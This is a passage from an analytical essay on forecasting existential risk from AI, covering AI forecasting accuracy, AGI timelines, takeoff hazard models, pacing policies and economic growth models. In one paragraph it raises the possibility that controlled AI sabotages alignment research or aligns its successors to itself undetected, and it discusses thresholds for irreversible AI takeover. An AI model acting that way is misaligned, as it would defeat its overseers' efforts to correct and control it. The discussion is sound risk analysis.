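Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams and update their forecasts. It also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were given, and that none reliably did better. The superforecasters' median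 didn't reliably beat the price either, so copying the market would have been a good strategy for people too.

Global catastrophes have no comparable market price for the models to copy, because a bet on one would be hard to collect. The closest substitute is other people's published forecasts, including those of the institute's own panel, which the models can find online. AIRO is therefore not fully independent of the human experts, but it doesn't simply repeat them, since its forecast for 2050 is three times theirs.

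*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a separate contest between ten professional forecasters from Metaculus and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by about 20 points. On questions that resolve within months, AI now forecasts about as well as very good human forecasters.

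That is little evidence of accuracy for probabilities near zero. Suppose a model gives 0.01 percent to events that really have a 0.1 percent chance. It is wrong by a factor of ten, but the error worsens its expected Brier score by less than 0.000001, too little to notice in a score of 0.101. A model could match the best superforecasters on ForecastBench and still be wrong by a factor of ten or more about every catastrophe on the dashboard.

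Taking the median of four models removes some of their individual errors but not the ones they share. The models come from two companies and were trained on much of the same text. If their errors were independent, averaging four equally accurate forecasts would halve the typical error. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, averaging would reduce the typical error by only about 8 percent. Agreement among three of the four on 2050 is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three people who reached their views separately. Companies also train their models in how to talk about the dangers of AI, which could push a model's forecasts in one direction on every question.

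No AI-caused global catastrophe has happened, so there is no record to correct these errors against. Forecasts of the smaller harms on the dashboard will be easier to check, because some of those harms may occur. But even if each event has a 0.14 percent chance, it would take more than 2,000 independent questions to expect three of the events to happen. AIRO can produce that many forecasts quickly, but most of them will be about the same few events.

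## Risk concentrated around the arrival of AGI

Some of the spread in the expert panel's and AIRO's forecasts may reflect only uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. Forecasters can separate that uncertainty from the danger by first estimating when AGI will arrive, then estimating how likely it is to lead to catastrophe if it arrives then.

### From arrival dates to a yearly risk

The calculation needs three inputs:

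- f(s), the chance that AGI arrives in year s;
- p(s), the chance that an arrival in year s leads to a catastrophe;
- G(u), the share of those catastrophes that happen within u years of the arrival.

The chance of a catastrophe by year t is the sum, over every arrival year s up to t, of

f(s) × p(s) × G(t − s)

If the catastrophe always follows the arrival of AGI immediately, G equals 1 and drops out of the calculation. We can then calculate the risk for a window from the sums at its start and end.

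Eli Lifland, now at the AI Futures Project, posted an early worked example in *Forecasting thread* under his username, elifland (2022). He described his estimates as exploratory. The first three columns below are his, and the last two are calculated from them, assuming that each period begins at the start of the year and that the catastrophe happens as soon as AGI arrives.

| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival | Catastrophe, given arrival | Chance of both | Hazard per year |
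|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% | 0.28% |
| 2025–2029 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% | 0.99% |
| 2030–2039 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% | 1.78% |
| 2040–2059 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.86% |
| 2060 or later | 38% | 45% | 17.1% | no end date |

The fourth column adds up to 50.45 percent, which is consistent with Lifland's overall estimate of about 50 percent. The hazard rises more than sixfold by the 2030s and then halves. If all of the 17.1 percent in the last row came before 2100, the hazard after 2060 would average 0.74 percent a year. It would be lower if some of that risk came after 2100.

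Nearly all of this rise and fall comes from the arrival dates. If Lifland had given a 50 percent chance of catastrophe in every row, the total would still be 50 percent and the hazard would still peak in the 2030s.

The hazard rates are also averages over two different situations. On Lifland's numbers, someone who reaches 2040 without a catastrophe faces a 37 percent risk from then on. But by 2040 people will presumably know whether AGI has arrived. If it hasn't, the remaining risk is 47 percent, and if it arrived safely, the remaining risk is zero.

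A lag between AGI and the catastrophe moves the risk later without changing the total. If the lag is five years and AGI arrival dates are spread evenly within each row, only arrivals before 2035 could cause a catastrophe before 2040, so the risk before 2040 falls from 21 to 13 percent. The right lag to assume depends on the definition of AGI, because a system that barely meets a weak definition may need years of improvement before it could overpower anyone. One commenter, Roddy MacSween, asked Lifland which definition he was using.

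Lifland thought a later arrival would be somewhat safer, mainly because researchers would have more time to solve the technical problem and build up their field. He was less sure that it would help governments and companies coordinate, since the companies in the lead by then might not care about alignment at all. McAleese expected time to help much more. His estimate would fall by a percentage point a year, to about 22 percent by 2050, when Lifland's would still be 50 percent. If we combine McAleese's estimate with Lifland's arrival dates, treating AGI and superintelligence as arriving together, the total risk is only about 20 percent. Faster progress on safety therefore makes the risk smaller but also concentrates it earlier, with about 70 percent of the total falling before 2040, compared with 41 percent of Lifland's.

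### Current forecasts of the date

The expert panel's median date for AGI, 2050, assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. The question also defined AGI strictly, according to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*. An AI system on the market has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost, and most of the panel has to agree that it does.

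If AGI arrives before 2100, the experts think there is a 25 percent chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 75 percent chance that it arrives by 2065. Multiplying by the 80 percent chance that it arrives before 2100 at all gives roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 percent by 2050, 60 percent by 2065 and 80 percent by 2100. The chance reaches 50 percent in about 2057.

The panel forecasts a 2 percent chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2050 and a 5 percent chance by 2100. Dividing each forecast by the chance of AGI by the same year gives 5 percent and about 6 percent. This is only a rough check, because the figures are medians from separate surveys and AI could cause a catastrophe before it meets the panel's definition of AGI. Still, the ratio is close to constant, which suggests that the panel's nearly flat hazard comes largely from uncertainty about when AGI will arrive.

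Other forecasters expect AGI much sooner. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the average Metaculus forecast in February 2026 was a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033. The article describes Metaculus's definition of AGI as poor. In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus put AGI fifty years away.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Three months earlier, the chance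 of so large a speedup by November was below 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, recounts that many other people revised their dates after the METR report, though plenty of skeptics remain. The expert panel answered in April and May, before the METR report and these revisions.

These differences in dates affect near-term risk more than most disagreements about how dangerous AGI is. Assuming a 50 percent chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives, the panel's dates imply a 10 percent risk by 2039, and the AI Futures Project's dates imply an 18 to 33 percent risk before 2028.

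### A takeoff of eighteen months

The AI Futures Project has also estimated the risk month by month during the arrival itself. Its period of concern runs from the "Automated Coder", when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI, to "top-expert-dominating AI". In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* listed four ways for the US government to slow this period down:

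- a temporary pause on improving frontier models;
- minimum shares of computing power for outside customers and for published safety research, such as 70 and 25 percent;
- a rule that companies may do AI research only with models at least, say, nine months old;
- a limit on the risk each company may create, judged by independent assessors with inside access.

The project used example numbers to show how a risk limit might work, stressing that it was highly uncertain about them. In its example, a full-speed takeoff lasting a year and a half carries a 75 percent risk of irreversible AI takeover. The limit lowers that risk to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. The project says this means an average risk of roughly 1 percent per company per month if there are three frontier companies.

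The project doesn't show how it got from 40 percent to 1 percent, but the figure can be checked with the formulas for cumulative hazard. In the unregulated takeoff, a 75 percent risk is a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Over eighteen months, that averages 0.077 a month, or about 2.6 percent a month for each of three companies. A 40 percent risk is a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.6), or 0.511. If the regulated takeoff also lasts eighteen months, that averages 0.95 percent a month for each company, which rounds to the project's 1 percent.

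But the limit is supposed to work partly by slowing companies down. The project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so a regulated takeoff might last thirty months. Over thirty months at 1 percent per company, the total risk would be about 60 percent. To keep the total at 40 percent, the limit would have to be about 0.57 percent per company.

The number of companies matters too, because a takeover by any company's AI is a catastrophe for everyone. Six companies that each used their full monthly 1 percent for eighteen months would create a total risk of about 66 percent without any of them breaking the rule. To limit the total, the government would have to divide a fixed monthly amount of risk among all the companies.

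Assessors would also have to agree on when a takeover happens. The project suggests several thresholds, from the point at which a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's data center to the death of more than a billion people. It prefers the early thresholds, though it admits that they are vague, because the later ones may be reached well after governments have lost the power to intervene. A forecast that uses an early threshold has a shorter lag than one based on deaths, even if both describe the same course of events.

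If top-expert-dominating AI has a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, and the takeoff that produces it carries a 75 percent risk of takeover, the risk of takeover before 2028 is about 26 to 49 percent. The arrival range is a forecast, but the project offered the 75 percent figure only as an example, so the result shouldn't be read as the project's own estimate.

The two numbers are also hard to reconcile. An eighteen-month takeoff that ends before 2028 must have begun by the middle of 2026, but in August the project's team still gave median dates between 2027 and 2030 for the Automated Coder. The November forecast therefore seems to require a shorter takeoff. At a constant hazard of 0.077 a month, a nine-month takeoff would carry only a 50 percent risk, so a faster takeoff would be safer. The team believes that faster takeoffs are riskier. A constant monthly hazard therefore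 describes the team's view poorly, even within these eighteen months.

### What slowing down does to the risk

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a more detailed model from the project's numbers. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. Gan gives the monthly hazard as

[h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the state risk, the hazard of operating a model of capability F for a month, and k(F) is the step risk, the hazard of each unit of capability gained. The number of units gained per month is v. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both hazards in the same proportion. Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to S halves them.

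If we ignore safety knowledge, halving the speed of the takeoff doubles the total operating hazard, because the takeoff spends twice as many months at each level of capability. The total step hazard stays the same, because the monthly hazard halves but lasts twice as long.

Suppose the operating and step hazards each contribute half of the 1.386, or 0.693, over an eighteen-month takeoff. Stretching the takeoff to thirty-six months doubles the operating part to 1.386 and leaves the step part at 0.693, so the total rises to 2.079 and the risk from 75 to 87.5 percent. Slowing down helps only if people use the extra time to learn how to reduce the hazards. If that knowledge halved every hazard, the total would be 1.04 and the risk 65 percent.

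In Gan's full scenario, reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research lengthens the takeoff from eighteen to thirty months. These minimums raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing, but lower it by almost 59 points if the research works as well as Gan assumes in the main case.

During a pause v is zero, so only the operating hazard of the current model remains. Gan's main example is a twelve-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing as usual. The first model is fairly safe, so a year of waiting adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard. Each month of research cuts all later hazard by 8.3 percent, so twelve months reduce it to 36 percent of its original level, from 1.386 to 0.493. Adding the 0.018 gives a cumulative hazard of 0.511, which is a 40 percent risk.

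That result isn't evidence that a pause would work so well. Gan chose the 8.3 percent to reproduce the AI Futures Project's 40 percent, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. The 75 percent is also only a scenario, and Gan mentions much lower estimates, including 25 percent from the forecasting group Samotsvety for a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers.

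The timing of the pause matters a great deal because the hazard in this scenario rises steeply. At full speed it starts at 0.0047 a month and ends at 1.20 a month, a rate that would give a 70 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months. This rise is also an assumption, based on the idea that more capable models are more dangerous and that progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. Fifteen months into the takeoff, the cumulative risk would be about 29 percent in Gan's scenario, compared with 68 percent at a constant hazard of 0.077 a month.

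In this model, a pause that begins after about month sixteen does more harm than good, because the current AI is already dangerous to operate and little hazard is left for new knowledge to reduce. The AI Futures Project argues for slowing down late in the takeoff, when smarter AI could do more useful safety research. Gan finds that pausing immediately is still best even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. Waiting is better only if much of what researchers learn from early models also stops applying to later ones. If both happen, and half the knowledge is lost over the takeoff, the best time to pause is a little after month nine. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether safety research on today's models will still be useful for their successors, which researchers can at least start to investigate now.

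Gan also finds that a pause can reduce risk even if nobody learns anything during it. Companies keep installing computer chips while they wait, so they progress faster afterwards and spend less time with each dangerous model. A twelve-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points this way. This result assumes that gaining a unit of capability is equally dangerous at any speed. If rushing makes each gain more dangerous, the faster progress after a pause could raise the risk instead.

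The model also shows why a monthly limit says so little about the total. Gan sets the limit at about 1.6 percent per company, close to the AI Futures Project's example, and gives companies thirty months to finish. Hazard at the limit throughout would add up to a 77 percent risk, slightly more than at full speed without any limit. The actual risk depends on how companies comply:

- If they carry on as usual and slow down only when they reach the limit, the risk is about 65 percent.
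- If they spend the first year entirely on safety research, then follow the original development schedule and put all their spare computing power into safety, it is 2 percent.

Both figures assume that safety research is as productive as in the main case. The safer plan would leave customers with no service for all thirty months, so companies are unlikely to choose it unless someone makes them.

Competition pushes companies to move faster and accept more risk. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares three companies racing for commercial leadership with the same companies under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff. The racing companies finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75 percent risk. Under the common rule, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the risk falls to 4.1 percent. In this model, the 75 percent figure depends mostly on the assumption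 that companies will race, and it would no longer apply if a government enforced the common rule.

The risk can also fall without any change in AGI's arrival date. Another companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), considers giving safety research extra computing power that would otherwise serve customers, so that every new capability still arrives on schedule. With a moderate loss of service, this lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent. If the risk starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent.

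### Whether the danger ends with the takeoff

All three of Gan's papers count only the hazard during the takeoff period, as does the AI Futures Project's 75 percent estimate. In the main scenario, the hazard climbs to 1.20 a month, then drops to zero when AI surpasses the top human experts. Gan argues that an AI this capable, if still under human control, could help align its successors. McAleese made a stronger version of this argument, that an aligned superintelligence would also remove every other existential risk.

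The scenario gives a 75 percent risk only because it assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff. Half of the final hazard, or 0.60 a month, comes from operating the AI, which people would presumably continue to do. If that hazard continued after the takeoff while safety research removed 8.3 percent of it each month, it would add about 7 to the cumulative hazard, and catastrophe would be almost certain.

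Gan tests two alternatives in which some danger remains after the takeoff. Both lower the hazard during the takeoff so that the overall risk at full speed is still 75 percent. In the first, a quarter of the cumulative hazard comes after the takeoff. In the second, the operating hazard carries on from its final level and fades as safety research continues, which puts about five sixths of the cumulative hazard after the takeoff. The table shows how many percentage points each policy takes off the risk, assuming a one-year delay for policies that delay development.

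| Danger after the takeoff | Minimum shares for customers and safety | Pause with extra safety research | Monthly risk limit | Older models for AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 54.8 | 10.5 | 6.8 |
| A quarter of the total | 60.3 | 54.3 | 19.8 | 12.4 |
| Operating hazard continues | 64.3 | 55.5 | 52.3 | 29.8 |

An early pause works about equally well in every row. The monthly limit and the rule about older models cause most of their delay late in the takeoff. They look far better if the danger continues, because what researchers learn in those last months then protects people for longer. A government unsure whether the danger will end therefore has less reason to dismiss these two policies than the top row suggests.

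The timing of the risk also changes when the operating hazard continues. The chance of a catastrophe during the takeoff itself is only about 21 percent, and most of the 75 percent comes later. Half of the remaining hazard falls within about eight months and 95 percent within three years, because safety research keeps reducing it. Even in this version, the risk is concentrated near the arrival of AGI rather than spread steadily over centuries.

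There are good reasons to doubt that the danger would fade this way. Gan's alternatives include the risk of operating the final AI but not the risk of building a better one, and companies are unlikely to stop at AI that merely beats human experts. The help from controlled AI may also be unreliable. The AI Futures Project wants to keep the newest models out of AI research partly because they could sabotage it or align the next model to themselves instead of to people. An AI capable of helping to align its successors is presumably also capable of sabotaging that work or aligning them to itself, and its developers might not be able to tell whether it was helping.

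Gan's model of pacing uses the rival country, which is about a year behind, only to set a deadline, and doesn't count the risk from its AI. If that country later went through its own takeoff with the same 75 percent risk, the chance that at least one of the two ended in takeover would be about 94 percent. The total would stay at 75 percent only if the AI from a successful first takeoff made the rival's takeoff safe or prevented it.

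## Economic models in which technology raises or lowers the risk

Gan's model covers the months around the arrival of AGI. Economists have also modeled existential risk over centuries, asking whether a society becomes safer as it grows richer and more advanced.

The main attempt to model how technology affects existential risk is by Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor who writes about AI. In the latest version of their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and may easily be high. Their main reason is that dangerous technology already exists, so stopping progress would leave people living with it indefinitely. The model covers all existential risks that people create, not only AI.

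### A planner who can buy safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an earlier version, give the equations. The level of technology, A, is also the most that people could consume if they gave up nothing for safety. A planner, who stands in for the government, chooses the share x of that maximum that people actually consume. Giving up the rest could mean paying for pandemic detection or banning a profitable but dangerous process. The hazard rate is

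h = k × A^α × x^β

Here k sets the overall scale. If x stays the same, a one percent rise in technology raises the hazard by about α percent. The exponent β gives the effect of consuming a larger share. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so people could lower the hazard by holding consumption steady and spending all the gains from new technology on safety. If β were smaller than α, people could avoid a catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards zero.

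Another number, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. If γ is 1.5, doubling people's consumption makes an extra dollar worth about 65 percent less to them.

At first the planner gives up nothing, because people are poor and the hazard is low, so the hazard rises with technology. Eventually safety becomes worth paying for. From then on, the planner compares the benefit of consuming one percent more, which is proportional to C^(1−γ), with the harm from a hazard that is β percent higher, which is proportional to β × h × V. C is consumption and V is the value of the future. The best policy makes the two equal, so

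h = C^(1−γ) / (βV)

When γ is above 1, V approaches a ceiling and the hazard falls as consumption grows. At γ = 1.5, quadrupling consumption eventually halves the hazard. Richer societies buy more safety because the money they give up matters less to them and they have a better future to lose.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an *existential risk Kuznets curve*, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops. The hazard falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. In this model, then, the risk per century can become constant in the long run if society keeps placing a high value on extra consumption.

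### How long the danger lasts

In their example, technology grows by 2 percent a year, γ is 1.5, and today's hazard is about 0.1 percent a year. The hazard peaks around 2049, and the chance of surviving indefinitely from 2024 onward is about 65 percent.

With their numbers, the model's hazard peaks at about 0.18 percent a year and then declines slowly, in the long run halving about every 170 years. The risk is about 14 percent in the first century and 9 percent in the second, if no catastrophe happens in the first. Half of the remaining hazard comes more than 160 years from now. Extending the first century's rate forever would overstate the second century's risk by about half. It would also make an eventual catastrophe certain, whereas the model gives a total risk of 35 percent.

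### Why faster growth can lower the total risk

Society faces the hazard at each level of technology only while it remains at that level. If progress were twice as fast, people would spend half as long at every dangerous level, and the cumulative hazard would halve. If people also expected a richer future, the planner would have more reason to protect it now.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a sudden jump in technology equal to ten years of growth. The hazard immediately rises by 22 percent, but the chance of surviving indefinitely also rises, by about 0.7 percentage points, because society has skipped ten years of risk.

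This jump would raise the risk for the next ten years from about 1.1 to 1.35 percent. It would barely change the risk for the next hundred, because the ten years that society skips are about as dangerous as the ten that enter the window at the far end. A forecaster could correctly report that the coming decade had become more dangerous, even though the total risk had fallen.

Stopping all progress would keep the hazard at 0.1 percent a year forever, so a catastrophe would eventually be certain. But the risk over the next century would be 9.5 percent, compared with 14 percent if growth continued, and the cumulative risk would stay lower for roughly three centuries. The argument against stopping therefore depends on caring about what happens after about 2300.

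A commenter in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* doubted that the argument works if the peak in risk is very high, as it might be with AGI. Suppose today's hazard is 0.01 percent a year and passing the peak carries a 50 percent risk. Stagnation would then take about 6,900 years to accumulate the same risk. The result still holds over an unlimited future, but few people would choose a policy on that basis when they could use even a fraction of those years to make the transition safer. The commenter also noted a third option, spending more on safety without slowing growth.

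### If progress itself is dangerous

So far, the hazard has come from the technology that exists, which makes it a state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider transition risk, their term for danger that comes from developing new technology. They multiply the hazard by the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ and halves the number of years, so it multiplies the total by 2^(ζ−1):

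- If ζ is 0.5, the cumulative hazard falls by 29 percent.
- If ζ is 1, it stays the same. The economist Charles Jones compares this case to Russian roulette, where the danger depends on how many times someone pulls the trigger and not on how quickly. Gan's step hazard works the same way.
- If ζ is 1.5, it rises by 41 percent.

These figures don't account for any change in policy. If all the risk came from progress, stopping completely would be safest. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog, quotes a passage from the latest version of the paper on what happens when existing technology also carries risk. The safest speed may then have an upper limit, but it stays above zero however small that risk is.

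The safest speed is above zero, which the blog takes as an argument against slowing down, but it can still be well below the current speed. Suppose existing technology adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly hazard and progress at today's speed adds 0.09, with ζ equal to 2. The safest speed is then a third of today's, and slowing to it lowers the cumulative hazard by 40 percent. If the two figures were swapped, the safest speed would be three times today's.

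Faster progress looks safer when the model assumes a good planner. Once the planner has started paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk whenever ζ is below 1 + β/(γ−1), which is 5 in the example, because a higher hazard leads the planner to spend more and the same spending protects against every experiment under way. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against many experiments at once, but each laboratory has to buy its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula overstates the effect. AI companies could share a method for detecting deceptive models, for instance, but each would still have to guard its own models.

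### When policy fails

The planner in this model doesn't have to care much about the distant future, but does have to respond to danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example without this response, in which safety improves on a fixed schedule regardless of technology. If technology grows slowly enough, the cumulative hazard is finite and humanity may survive. Speeding up technology can make it infinite, so that a catastrophe is certain.

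Competition might keep policy from responding. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft, one commenter argued that countries, however rich, may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. The model leaves this out because it has a single planner.

In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the Australian minister and economist Andrew Leigh argues more broadly that too little is spent on safety. A country that pays for safety protects everyone, so each government has a reason to let others pay. Future generations have the most to lose but can't vote or buy protection. Companies earn more from new capabilities than from safety measures that also benefit their rivals. Leigh cites a model by Jones in which spending more than 8 percent of GDP a year to reduce AI's existential risk is worthwhile even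 for people who care only about themselves. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly 0.0001 percent of world output. That is far below 8 percent, although they think the estimate greatly understates society's sacrifice, partly because it leaves out the cost of regulation.

Wealth might still help competitors stop racing. Currie's (2026) draft paper, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, models a race and finds that if racing makes the competitors richer, they eventually become rich enough to quit. Until then, they often invest less in safety than a planner would, though a leader with a large advantage may be able to invest as much as the planner and still win.

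### A hazard that keeps rising

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2026) model what happens if nobody responds to the risk. An AI that takes over the world's main decisions may be misaligned from the start and cause extinction soon afterwards, or its goals may suit people at first but prove impossible to correct when circumstances change. If AI arrival, takeover, initial misalignment and later failure each have a 50 percent chance, given the steps before them, the total risk is about 19 percent. A third of that comes from later failure.

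In one version of the delayed failure, economic growth has side effects, such as pollution or new weapons, that the AI doesn't recognize as dangerous. The hazard grows with the logarithm of consumption:

h(t) = ε × ln C(t)

The number ε sets how strongly consumption raises the hazard. Consumption grows exponentially at a rate g, and Growiec and Prettner measure it in multiples of the minimum that people need to survive. If it starts at that minimum, C(t) = e^(gt) and the hazard is εgt, which rises in a straight line. The expected survival time follows in three steps:

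1. Adding up the hazard from 0 to t gives a cumulative hazard of εgt²/2.
2. The chance of surviving to time t is therefore e^(−εgt²/2).
3. The expected survival time is the area under that curve. The area under e^(−at²) from zero to infinity is ½√(π/a), and here a is εg/2, so the answer is √(π/(2εg)).

Suppose the risk is ten percent in the first century. Then εg × 100²/2 must equal −ln(0.9), or 0.1054, so εg is about 0.0000211. The expected survival time is √(π/0.0000421), or about 273 years. If the hazard were constant, with the same first-century risk, it would be 949 years. Under the rising hazard, the risk in the second century is 27 percent.

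The 273 years begin when AI takes over, not today. People already consume far more than they need to survive, so the hazard would start above zero. If consumption began at ten times the minimum and the first century's risk were still ten percent, the expected survival time would be about 336 years with 5 percent growth and 286 years with 30 percent growth.

For a given ε, quadrupling the growth rate halves the expected survival time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach the opposite conclusion about growth mainly because their planner responds to the danger. Growiec and Prettner themselves expect the hazard to rise and then fall if the AI can correct its goals.

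Growiec and Prettner also test a hazard that rises with consumption toward a ceiling. With their settings and 30 percent growth, starting from the minimum, the hazard gets within 5 percent of the ceiling after about 37 years and is almost constant from then on. Under this formula, a 10 percent risk in the first century gives an expected survival time of about 685 years. Growiec and Prettner offer no data for choosing between the two formulas, although the choice changes the expected survival time by a factor of 2.5.

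### Which assumptions have evidence behind them

The evidence best supports a γ above 1. Both papers cite studies of how people work, save and take risks, most of which put γ between 1 and 2. But Growiec and Prettner warn that individuals' attitudes to risk may be a poor guide to how much extinction risk humanity should accept, and that the decision may fall to a few company heads who are unusually willing to take risks.

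Some evidence also supports the idea that richer societies buy more safety. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), models with this feature seem consistent with the data. That evidence doesn't show that safety spending can reduce existential risk fast enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose α and β partly to produce a clear graph, and nobody has measured ζ or ε. According to a forum *Summary* of his argument, the philosopher David Thorstad criticized an earlier version of their model for tying the risk to consumption when technology plausibly drives the worst dangers. The newer model lets technology raise the hazard directly, but still assumes that giving up consumption can more than offset the increase.

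Growiec and Prettner's growth rates look high for the near future. They test 5 to 40 percent a year, based on how fast computing power has grown. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, reach 15 percent by 2030 only in their extreme scenario. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider rates above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a baseline. If ε were set so that 30 percent growth gave a 10 percent risk in the first century, 4.5 percent growth would give a risk of only 1.6 percent.

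### Whether the models carry over to AI

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result about faster growth applies when all technologies speed up together. Speeding up AI alone, ahead of the research that makes it safe, could raise the total risk even in their framework.

AGI could also arrive too quickly for rising wealth to help much. Over an eighteen-month takeoff, even 30 percent annual growth would lower the hazard the planner is willing to accept by only about a fifth. In Gan's main scenario, the monthly hazard rises about 250-fold in that time. If the underlying danger rose that much just as the planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example began spending on safety, the planner would give up almost nine-tenths of consumption, and the hazard would only triple. A real government could give up much less consumption by restricting the AI, but it would have to notice the danger and act within months.

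The companies building AI have weaker reasons to limit the risk than the planner does. In the planner's formula, the acceptable hazard is the benefit of taking a risk divided by the harm it might do. A company that received a tenth of the benefit but counted only a thousandth of the harm would accept a hazard a hundred times higher. Greater wealth wouldn't necessarily correct this, because richer customers also pay more for capable AI.

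Governments could make up the difference through bans and regulation, which count as safety in the model along with research. The falling part of the curve is therefore more plausible for AI if rich countries can agree on rules and enforce them. If safety is left to competing companies, the model gives little reason to expect the hazard to fall as society gets richer.

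## The case for and against the same risk in every century

Economists' models let the risk of extinction rise and fall as society grows richer. A much simpler model keeps it the same in every century. Toby Ord devised this model and summarized it in an appendix to *The Precipice*, and Tom Adamczewski wrote a longer exposition. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, then used it to argue against a common view among people who worry about extinction, that reducing the risk is more valuable when the risk is higher. He argued that if the risk is high in every century, humanity probably doesn't have long left whatever happens in this one, so there is less future to save. His conclusion about value depends almost entirely on how the risk changes over time.

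### What the future is worth at a constant risk

The model assumes that every century humanity completes has the same value, v, that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and that nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of completing the first century is 1 − r, the chance of completing the first two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

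Multiplying every term by 1 − r gives the same series without its first term. So V(1 − r) = V − v(1 − r), which rearranges to

V = v(1 − r)/r

At 10 percent per century, the future is worth nine centuries. At 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave all later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus V for the later ones, which adds up to v/r. The gain is fr × v/r = fv, which does not depend on r. Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk was 10 percent or 1 percent. At 10 percent, the cut adds one percentage point to the chance of survival, and survivors can expect a future worth ten centuries, counting this one. At 1 percent, it adds a tenth of a point, but the future is worth a hundred centuries.

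Suppose instead that the risk is 10 percent in this century and 0.01 percent in each later one. If humanity survives this century, the later centuries are worth 9,999v. Adding v for this century and multiplying by the 90 percent chance of survival gives 9,000v. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth f × 0.1 × 10,000v, or 1,000fv. Reducing the risk from 10 to 9 percent is therefore worth a hundred centuries, compared with a tenth of a century under the constant rate. A forecast of 10 percent risk over the next hundred years is consistent with both cases.

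The published version of Thorstad's paper, *High risk, low reward* (2023), also tests other assumptions. With a constant 10 percent risk, the same cut is worth one century by his formulas if the value of later centuries grows linearly, 19 if it grows with the square of time, and about 540 if it grows with the cube. Cubic growth would require something like humanity spreading through space in every direction, and Thorstad doubts that this would start soon enough. If the value of centuries doesn't grow, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century at once is worth only 1.1 centuries.

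### How short the danger must be, and how far it must fall

The *time of perils* is the hypothesis that existential risk is high for a limited period and then becomes very low. The idea goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Thorstad thinks it is the best way to defend the view he attacks, but he shows that the defense works only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is tiny.

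If the danger lasts N centuries and the later risk is s, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of reaching safety by fr(1 − r)^(N−1). Safety is worth v(1 − s)/s, so the gain is the product of the two, plus at most fv for the dangerous centuries themselves. Here is the value, in centuries, of reducing this century's risk from 10 to 9 percent:

| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
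|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
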